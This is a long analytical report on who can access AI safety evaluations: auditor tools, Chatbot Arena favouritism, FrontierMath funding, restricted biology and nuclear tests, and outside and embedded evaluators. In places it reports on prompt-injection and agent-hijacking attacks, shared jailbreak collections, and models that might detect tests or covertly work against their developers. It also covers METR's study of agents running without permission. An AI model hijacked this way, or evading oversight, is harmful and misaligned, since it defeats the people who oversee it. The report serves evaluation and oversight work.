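Most free tests are in English and use only text. Contreras argues that a model can follow safety rules in English but break them in a language with less training data. He also cites a count of more than 200 safety evaluations, the vast majority of them for text-based systems. He sells a product that works in several languages and can test image generators, so he has an interest in describing these gaps as large, but the general picture is hard to dispute.

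The gap is a problem for small developers because serving a neglected language is one of the more obvious ways they can compete. A company with a Swahili voice assistant could run hundreds of free English text tests and learn little about its product. Translating the questions helps somewhat, but a translator may not know which local insults or scams to include. MLCommons added a French version of AILuminate in 2025, but each further language needs new prompts and checks on the judges. Inspect Evals includes tests with images, but AISI describes these as tests of understanding, and a model can understand a picture and still give dangerous advice about it.

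Auditor models could make it cheaper to test in new languages, since a developer can ask the auditor to speak Swahili, for example. But it is hard to know whether to trust the scores when there are no correctly marked examples to compare them with. *SimpleAudit*, a lighter alternative to Petri, proposes three substitute checks: the tool should separate models known to be safe from ones known to be unsafe, the scores should depend mainly on the model being tested, and they should stabilize as the tester repeats the audit.

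The developers report that their tool passes, as does Petri. When they compared a safe model with an unsafe one, their tool gave the safe one the better score between 89% and 100% of the time. Differences between the tested models accounted for about half the variation in scores, and after ten repeats the scores were stable to within about one point in 100. But the developers were testing their own tool, and the 89% to 100% range covers only the combinations of auditor and judge that they considered reliable. A small company would have to find a reliable combination for its own language. Even then, the judge could separate very safe models from very unsafe ones but miss subtler harms that a native speaker would notice at once.

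### Paying again for the same runs

The EvalEval Coalition thinks that testers waste much of their money repeating one another's work. On Hugging Face, it describes a frontier laboratory, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run overlapping sets of models on the same benchmark. They usually publish a single accuracy figure, which is of little use to the next tester without the prompts, the scaffold and the result on each question.

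EvalEval's remedy, Every Eval Ever, is a standard format for results. It defines what each file must contain and comes with programs that check the files and convert results from Inspect, EleutherAI's harness and HELM. Dozens of contributors have added results to a shared collection on Hugging Face. The format is free to use, but someone has to store the detailed results and check that they contain nothing private or dangerous.

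The coalition argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than every method of shortening tests combined. That seems too strong for agent benchmarks, since shortening already cuts their cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5, while using a result twice can at best halve total spending. The claim is more plausible for tests that require the agent to train a model, which can hardly be shortened.

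Reusing published results also helps the developer of a new model least, because nobody else has run that model. The ten-person company still has to pay for every test of its fine-tune. It could avoid paying to test the original model for comparison if somebody had already published results with the same scaffold and settings. At eight attempts on each of 50 tasks, that would save 400 rollouts, or $736 at the average price. Published results for each task could also provide the pass rates that shorter tests require. But outside evaluators and researchers who compare many well-known models would benefit most.

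### Who keeps the tools running

Anthropic handed its AI testing tool, Petri, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs with the release of version 3.0 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 8 May 2026). Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI company so that people would see its results as neutral. This is sensible, since a developer might hesitate to have its model tested with a competitor's tool.

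However, Anthropic's researchers created the original scenarios and scoring dimensions, and even after the transfer, the examples in Meridian Labs' instructions use Claude models as both auditor and judge. If Claude favours answers that resemble its own, other developers' models will score worse than they should. Anthropic evidently takes this kind of bias seriously, because it was one of the four behaviours in the first Bloom tests. Users can choose a different judge or score the same transcripts with judges from two companies. In the earlier example, a second judge would add only about $77, and users could then read the transcripts on which the two judges disagree most.

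Much of this free software now depends on a few people. The creator of Inspect founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that has a large part in both Inspect and Petri. A single account on PyPI, the site that distributes most Python software, lists Inspect, Inspect Evals and eight related packages. Other people may also have permission to publish them, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. But contributors can leave at any time, and the Inspect Evals appeal shows that a heavily used project can still be short of paid reviewers for their work.

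A sale can bring a free testing tool steadier money. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a start-up founded in 2024. Promptfoo began as a free program for testing prompts and models and later added a paid platform. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), Promptfoo tests AI applications for problems such as data leaks and prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material a model reads. The companies did not disclose the price.

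*Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by the founders Webster and D'Angelo, says that more than 350,000 developers had used the program and 130,000 were active each month. This is much better evidence of use by ordinary developers than exists for Inspect or Petri, but it is the company's own count and does not show how many of these developers work for small companies. The founders also wrote that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on Promptfoo.

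They promised that Promptfoo would remain open source and keep serving its users and customers. OpenAI also promised to continue the free project while building the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that use AI agents. The project page now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and still offers the code under the MIT licence, which Inspect also uses.

That licence probably protects users better than the promises do, because OpenAI cannot withdraw it from code it has already released. If OpenAI closed the project, anyone could copy the last free version and keep developing it. The bigger risk is that OpenAI slowly neglects the free version. Tests for prompt injection need constant updating as attackers find new tricks, and OpenAI could reserve the best new tests for Frontier without breaking its promise to keep the project open source. Volunteers could try to keep the free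 tests up to date, but Inspect Evals needed about three full-time staff just to answer its users promptly and fix its tests.

OpenAI also has some reason to maintain the free version, since developers who like it may buy Frontier. A start-up choosing between OpenAI's models and a competitor's should be a little more careful, because OpenAI now owns the test. The start-up can read the code and run the same questions through Inspect as a check, if it has an engineer with time.

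## Case histories of restricted tests and preferential access

Developers cannot simply download most tests for the gravest dangers, partly because of contamination, which happens when models are trained on the test material. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Cisco wrote a benchmark for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them. The ten-person company, whose model advises network administrators, might learn a lot from that benchmark, but Cisco built it for internal use.

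The test material can also be dangerous. A question about why a virus culture failed, together with the right answer, amounts to expert advice, and a few hundred of them would make a useful manual. Anyone who reads a cyber test built on unpublished flaws can learn how to break into real software. Much of the information needed for a realistic nuclear question is classified. Owners also restrict tests for commercial reasons, either because they charge for each use or because a funder wants something its competitors don't get.

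Test owners have good reason to hide questions from every developer, however large, to prevent contamination. They also have reason to withhold dangerous questions from anyone who can't store them safely, and to charge for access to cover their costs. None of these reasons justifies showing a test to one trustworthy developer and refusing another. The best-documented cases of favouritism involve Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath. Neither measures safety, but a safety test could easily go wrong in the same ways.

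### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as an academic project, and AI companies were soon boasting about their places in its ranking. The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

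P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A)/400))

A model 50 points ahead should win about 57% of its contests, and one 100 points ahead about 64%. The votes measure which answers people prefer, so a high score is no evidence of safety.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 contests in early 2025 to find out who was testing models under assumed names. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open-weight models appeared less often than closed ones. They are therefore not neutral, though they disclose this.

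Singh and colleagues found that the site let some developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's ranking for images. Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one, and university laboratories had none. Singh and colleagues infer that the site had told only certain developers about the option.

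Choosing the best of many variants raises the published score even if the variants are equally good, because some will be lucky with their voters. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain in points, but their paper reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures cannot both come from one simulation, because adding variants under the same assumptions cannot reduce the average gain.

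Their experiment on the real site is more useful. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were roughly ±20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above its true level by chance, and any further gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

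Developers also collected user data from the site, since each contest sends a real person's prompt to two models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 68 times as much as the leading academic and nonprofit laboratories combined. Several policies contributed to this:

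- Private variants collect prompts too. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
- The site showed some models far more often. On their busiest days, individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of contests, while Reka's never exceeded 3.3%.
- A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt sent to it. One whose model runs on somebody else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its contests.
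- The site had quietly stopped showing 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had dropped 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of closed ones.

To test how useful the data was, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. They used an AI judge to compare each version with a small Llama model on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the 30% version 42.7% and the 70% version 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the two versions with Arena data did slightly worse than the one without. The experiment shows why a company might train on its Arena prompts, but it does not show that any company did so.

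Removing models also distorts the ranking of those that remain. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues withdrew one halfway through, just as users switched to a different kind of question. The final ranking differed from the one they got by keeping all four, because the withdrawn model's earlier results still counted towards its opponents' scores.

The operators replied that any developer could submit as many models as it wanted, so a developer that submitted fewer was not being treated unfairly. They said they had publicly described pre-release testing since March 2024, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody else could use. They did agree to change how often the site showed each model. They had already tightened their rules in April 2025, when it emerged that Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was an unreleased version tuned for conversation. The operators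 have since turned the project into a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, including some that it ranks.

Part of their reply is fair. Picking the variant people prefer is ordinary product development, and new votes after release should gradually correct scores that were high by luck. But a rule that lets any developer test privately does little to help a start-up that doesn't know about it.

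Choosing the best of several results would do more harm on a safety test. Suppose a test is noisy enough that a model which ought to fail has a 10% chance of passing. A developer that submits three equally unsafe variants has a 27% chance of getting at least one false pass, and with 27 variants the chance is 94%. A larger company would look safer than a start-up only because it could afford more attempts.

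Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Developers should retest a model after repairing it, so a safety test would have to allow repeat attempts. The operator could publish the number of attempts and use new questions each time.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models could then solve about 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter. On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was funding it.

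Epoch explained the terms in January 2025, after contributors and others complained. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

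Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it, but Epoch's test used a different model version, computing budget and set of problems from OpenAI's. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it had an advantage. It could study which problems its models failed and adjust its methods, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch to run the test and report a score.

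A secret safety test could be funded the same way as FrontierMath, which measures mathematical ability. Hard questions are expensive, frontier developers have the money, and a small nonprofit is in a weak position to refuse their terms. If a frontier developer commissioned a secret biology test with similar access to the questions, it could prepare for them, while a start-up could not. Epoch's 50 withheld solutions are a partial remedy. A better one is to give the funder no more access than any other developer and to disclose its identity from the start, though a company hoping for an advantage may then offer less money.

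### Virology and nuclear tests

The *Virology Capabilities Test*, from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, measures whether a model can troubleshoot complicated laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their fields. SecureBio considers this ability inherently dual-use, meaning useful to both legitimate researchers and people who want to cause harm.

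SecureBio keeps the questions private, so a developer has to ask it to test a model or share a copy. Several frontier developers have published their models' scores, so the largest companies can clearly get access. There is much less evidence about whether smaller ones can.

SecureBio does have a simple procedure for other sensitive material. CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora* is a request form for collections of biology papers, which researchers use to test methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.) Applicants list their affiliations and every collaborator who may see the data, and agree not to pass it on without permission. The form includes instructions to email if nothing arrives within 24 hours. An applicant with no institution can enter "N/A", so an unknown start-up can at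 least apply. An answer key for virology problems probably needs stricter checks, but the procedure for requesting it could be just as easy to find.

Anthropic had to work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, on nuclear weapons risks. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. They wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could legally see it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations, and generated hundreds of artificial prompts to test the classifier. NNSA checked the labels. Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA didn't have to reveal classified information and Anthropic didn't have to hand over users' conversations.

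The classifier monitors a model in use, but the artificial prompts could serve as a safety test for any model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic gives an overall accuracy of 96.2%, which implies that almost three quarters of the test prompts were dangerous. Dangerous prompts are much rarer in real conversations, and once in use the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of news from the Middle East. A developer with different users would have to test the classifier again on its own traffic.

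It is less clear who can obtain any of this. In one passage Anthropic hopes the partnership will be a blueprint for "any AI developer", and in another it offers the resources to "other leading AI companies". It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A company following the blueprint would also need NNSA as a partner, and NNSA's experts are unlikely to have time to work with each start-up for a year.

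Tests that contain no secrets would be easier to share. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reports on workshops with nuclear security experts, who stressed that an attacker's main obstacle is obtaining nuclear material rather than knowledge. They suggested concentrating on theft and sabotage at nuclear sites, which evaluators can study without the most highly classified information, although details of particular sites' security are still sensitive. The Forum says its future work may include shared tests that use no sensitive or classified information. Small developers could safely use such tests if the Forum gave them access.

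### Sharing within the Frontier Model Forum

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous abilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for questions about biology and cybersecurity that could serve good or bad purposes. These datasets would be very useful to the ten-person company, whose model has to answer questions about networks without helping attackers.

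Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets three conditions for joining. A company must:

- provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- have a record of safety work, including published guidelines, a review process that can delay or stop a release, and support for outside research and evaluation;
- take part in the Forum's activities and contribute money for at least three years.

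In mid-2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The first condition excludes the ten-person company, however careful it is. It might not exclude a challenger, because Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* generously defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. In AISI's cyber tests, the best open-weight models were well under 12 months behind the frontier, so a challenger's model could meet that definition. The challenger would still have to commit money for three years and show a safety record, which is hard to build without access to good tests.

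Some of these conditions make sense for sharing jailbreaks, since a careless recipient could leak them to people who would use them. But a company without a frontier model can also be good at keeping secrets. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. It also wants to give the wider safety community access to tools that are too sensitive to publish, and that community might eventually include smaller developers.

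The Forum's members also have commercial interests in common. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to share information about competitors that copy their models by training cheaper ones on the outputs. They present this partly as a safety matter, because the copies may lack safeguards, but it also protects their profits. The board is made up of the members' representatives, so they would be deciding whether to help companies that might undercut them.

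OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning another body, which would set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they want to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), they are modelling it on the US financial industry's self-regulator, which oversees brokers. That regulator answers to a government agency, and by law it must generally admit any registered broker that meets its standards, however small. If the AI companies copied that rule, a small developer would have a much better claim to whatever tests the new body adopts. But without government oversight, the founders could change the rule.

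### Keeping questions secret and admission open

A test's owner can keep the questions secret without choosing which developers benefit from the test. The simplest way is to run the test for any developer that asks and return only the results, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's hidden prompts. If the owner runs the test on its own machines, the risk of leaks is little reason to turn small companies away.

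Some developers need more than a score, because they can't tell from a failing score what to repair. The test's owner could give every developer its total score, give results by topic to those that identify themselves and accept basic security rules, and show sample questions only to vetted staff with secure storage. A ten-person company can't match Google's size, but it can put two people through a background check and buy a computer that never goes online, so security checks can keep the questions safe without shutting out small companies.

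Closed models are harder to test because the developer won't share the weights and the test's owner won't share the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which the evaluator and the model's owner each need to know something the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer guards closely. The developer may want to monitor the evaluator's activity to make sure it stays within agreed limits, which would reveal the questions.

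Developers currently usually have the advantage over evaluators. Evaluators typically reach a closed model through the developer's own servers, and can rely only on the developer's assurance that nobody is logging the test. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully secret questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and polluted more the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need to look for such signs, since it usually knows when a test is taking place.

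A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read, could keep the developer's model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions secret from the developer. Each side encrypts its files, and the processor produces a signed record of the program it is about to run. If it matches the program both sides agreed on, each releases its key to the enclave, which decrypts the files, runs the test and outputs only the scores. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, but in the versions that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed, the developer could still see the whole audit.

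If only a score leaves the enclave after an agent test, nobody outside can read the transcripts to check whether a broken tool caused the model to fail. The two sides could agree to release a few transcripts to a neutral reader, but then they would both have to trust that reader.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to help. Anthropic said that it could have helped an outside evaluator find worrying behaviour in its model if it had known more about the evaluator's methods. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that this help is lost but think the extra independence may be worth it. They suggest that developers instead give evaluators more information about the model, which they can do without seeing the test questions.

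### One request from application to release

Suppose a nonprofit has a secret cyber test. It publishes its conditions, which require an applicant to identify itself, intend to release the model, pay a fee based on its revenue and let the nonprofit publish the result. A ten-person company applies six weeks before its planned release. The nonprofit checks the application and either gives the company a test date or explains which condition it has not met. The company can appeal to someone who did not make the decision.

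The company uploads its model with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anybody alters it. The nonprofit runs the test in a sealed network, with a number of attempts fixed in advance, and reads enough transcripts to catch broken tasks. A week later the company learns, without seeing the questions, that its model is no better than the original at most kinds of attack but is much more likely to help a user steal passwords.

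The company retrains the model and applies again. The nonprofit uses new questions about password theft, repeats some of the other questions in case the retraining has caused new problems, and publishes both results. After the release, anyone who downloads the weights can calculate their hash and confirm that the nonprofit tested the same version. A similar check would have revealed that Meta's Arena entry differed from the model it released.

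A challenger with a closed model would go through the same steps, except that its weights would be placed in an enclave and somebody would have to certify that customers get the same version. Both companies might still wait a long time if frontier developers book early and fill the nonprofit's calendar. The nonprofit could reserve some places for smaller developers and publish its waiting times, but it would then have to test some frontier models later.

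Several parts of this are already in use. MLCommons tests models on hidden prompts, Epoch runs FrontierMath for developers that never see the problems, and CAIS and SecureBio release sensitive biology papers through a public form. The enclave is the least tested part. Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration by Andrew Trask and others that could run only a benchmark and still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. That hardly matters for the ten-person company, which is about to publish its weights anyway, and a nonprofit could test them on ordinary computers. The company mainly needs a good secret test whose owner is willing to publish its admission rules and take small customers.

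## Records of which developers' models outsiders test

Most outside evaluators don't seem to publish rules on whose models they will accept, so the best guide is whose models they have tested. System cards, evaluators' reports and safety indices list many outside testers for models from four large American companies and very few for other developers' models.

### Nine large developers

The fullest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine AI companies from public documents and a survey. Seven outside experts graded the evidence. One indicator is whether outsiders tested a company's flagship model before release. The previous edition, from December 2025, covered eight companies and older models.

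| Company | Outside testers, December 2025 | Outside testers, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AISI, Apollo Research | UK AISI |
| OpenAI | Nine named organisations | Six named organisations, including CAISI, UK AISI and Apollo |
| Google DeepMind | Some, unnamed | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta | None mentioned | Eight named organisations, including Apollo, SecureBio and Deloitte |
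| xAI | Some, unnamed | None specified |
| Z.ai | A Chinese state research academy | None, according to the company |
| DeepSeek | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Mistral | Not covered | None mentioned |

The July edition names thirteen outside organisations, all of which worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. One of them, METR, did work for OpenAI that did not directly concern the listed model. Some names recur. For example, Apollo is listed for three of the four companies in the July edition and for Anthropic in the previous one.

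What companies report about outside testing can change quickly. Meta mentioned no outside tests of Llama 4 but named eight organisations that tested its next flagship, Muse Spark. Z.ai's survey answers changed in the opposite direction, but the institute had revised its questions about outside evaluators, so the two answers may not be comparable.

The institute also looked for mentions of outside experts checking the developer's own safety evaluations, which would be closer to an audit. It found none for any of the nine models. A lack of money is very unlikely to explain this at Google or Meta.

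The institute chose the companies partly by their Chatbot Arena ranking, and it wanted at least one from each of three continents. The index therefore does not cover universities, nonprofits or companies of ten people.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anybody's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Participants could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, so readers can't tell from the list of participants whether another company joined and then withdrew.

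### Tests with and without the developer's help

In a cooperative test, the developer gives the evaluator something the public can't get, such as an early version of the model or one without safeguards, and usually gets some control in return. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account (METR, 2026).

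Cooperating with outside testers can be very useful to a developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested the ChatGPT Agent product under a voluntary agreement and found two new security flaws. When CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had skilled attackers from the government look for holes in its product, a service the ten-person company would also be very glad to have.

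Outsiders can test a released model without permission if its weights are public or they can buy access. Most outside testing of Chinese open-weight models seems to happen this way. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. In October 2026, Apollo reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models. CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights were released, so it is an in-between case.

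In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated, each running its internal safety tests on the other's public models and publishing the results.

| Type of developer | Tests with the developer's cooperation | Tests of released models |
|---|---|---|
| US frontier companies | Thirteen named organisations at four companies, none named for xAI's latest listed model | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models |
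| Chinese open-weight developers | One state body at Z.ai in 2025, none mentioned at DeepSeek or Alibaba | CAISI on DeepSeek and Kimi, UK AISI on Kimi, Apollo on GLM-5.3 |
| Smaller commercial developers | None mentioned at Mistral; Singapore's pilot paired 17 organisations with testers of finished applications | Researchers' runs of public benchmarks, such as Han and Takahashi's on fine-tuned Llama models |
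| Universities and nonprofits | No index covers them | MLCommons graded an Allen Institute model on hidden prompts |

Mistral fits poorly in its row because it has far more money than most companies there. The last two rows are short partly because nobody has compiled a list for them.

Broader surveys exist for social harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 later evaluations. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. According to interviews, developers tended to give such reporting low priority unless it helped sell the product or the law required it. But testing whether a model can break into a network takes more money and access than testing a public chatbot for bias, which a university group can do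 with a modest budget and no special access.

### How evaluators choose

According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's account of its first year, the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general abilities. It judged this partly by how much computing power a developer had used in training. It admitted that this approach could miss other risky systems.

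The ten-person company's model would not meet this criterion, since it is a specialised version of somebody else's model. Yet the institute also wrote that a more sophisticated approach would include retesting systems after significant changes, and its example was fine-tuning for a specific domain, which is what the company did.

Small developers could benefit more from how UK AISI divides its work. A light, automated round takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If it finds something worrying, the institute has people look for attacks by hand, and the deepest tests take several weeks. If an institute offered only the light round to any developer, it would spend little expert time on each and could save its experts for the models that did badly.

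The other evaluators have reason to pass over small developers whether or not they accept fees. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and Google DeepMind pays its testers for their time, so a commercial evaluator can work entirely for rich developers. An evaluator that accepts no fees can choose the models it expects to learn most from, and it will usually learn more about catastrophic risk from a frontier model than from a fine-tuned chatbot.

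### Money, staff and time

Evaluators have substantial new funding. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Two years earlier, it shared about $38 million with the research organisation RAND for a project to build tests for frontier developers. RAND (2024) promised that sharing the resulting tools would significantly lower the barrier for newer organisations.

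Staff are harder to find. Business Standard reported that METR was struggling to hire, but METR wrote in its June progress report that it was pleased with the strong interest from candidates and with the people it had hired. Both may be right if demand for evaluators is growing faster than METR can recruit. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, or nobody can audit that role's work. By this standard, even a well-staffed nonprofit could cover only a few large companies at once.

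Frontier developers also want their tests done quickly. In the July index, the longest continuous access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind had given an outside evaluator before release was two to three weeks. Google's figure in the previous edition was three to five weeks. UK AISI's deepest tests might not fit into the shorter window. At OpenAI, the outside tests finished after the company had put the model into broad internal use.

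A short window means that an evaluator has to keep people free for whenever the next model arrives, which could help smaller developers. An evaluator that runs eight three-week tests a year has 28 other weeks, and a start-up with a flexible release date could have its model tested in one of the gaps.

Commercial evaluators are adding capacity. Meta's eight testers included Deloitte, Irregular, Scale AI and Faculty, an AI company that Accenture now owns. Companies like these will presumably test any model whose developer can pay, so a small developer with some money may find them easier to hire than METR. Buyers should check who owns a tester, since Meta itself has owned almost half of Scale AI since 2025.

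### Evaluators move into the companies

In the autumn of 2026, frontier developers began taking on embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outsiders access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control:

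- controls on what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary. It contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). In December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

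Anthropic and OpenAI had already made some appointments by then.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture, through Faculty | Red-teaming, models' behaviour and safeguards | At least $1 billion expected from each of the two companies over five years |
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six researchers |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months |
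| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Not stated |

The details come from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (a summary of a TechCrunch report), and announcements quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its agreements to the accord.

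Critics replied that OpenAI had given much less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answered that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

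### Conflicts of interest

The objection to Accenture is that it has a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). A harsh report on Claude could damage a product that Accenture helps sell.

On the day Anthropic announced its evaluation deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators that frontier companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. Accenture seems to fail the second condition.

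Anthropic replied that the work was urgent, so it would pay Accenture directly for now, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also said it would use several evaluators and that Accenture would work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A second evaluator would help if it examined the same things as Accenture. But a promise about long-run funding doesn't change who pays for the first reports, and working for several AI companies could give Accenture more clients to please.

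OpenAI says it never makes payment conditional on the results. That rules out rewarding testers for favorable results, but under the accord AI companies may still choose and pay their own auditors, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about its outside testers, the company listed only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it.

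Refusing fees doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though it accepts free model credits. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions.

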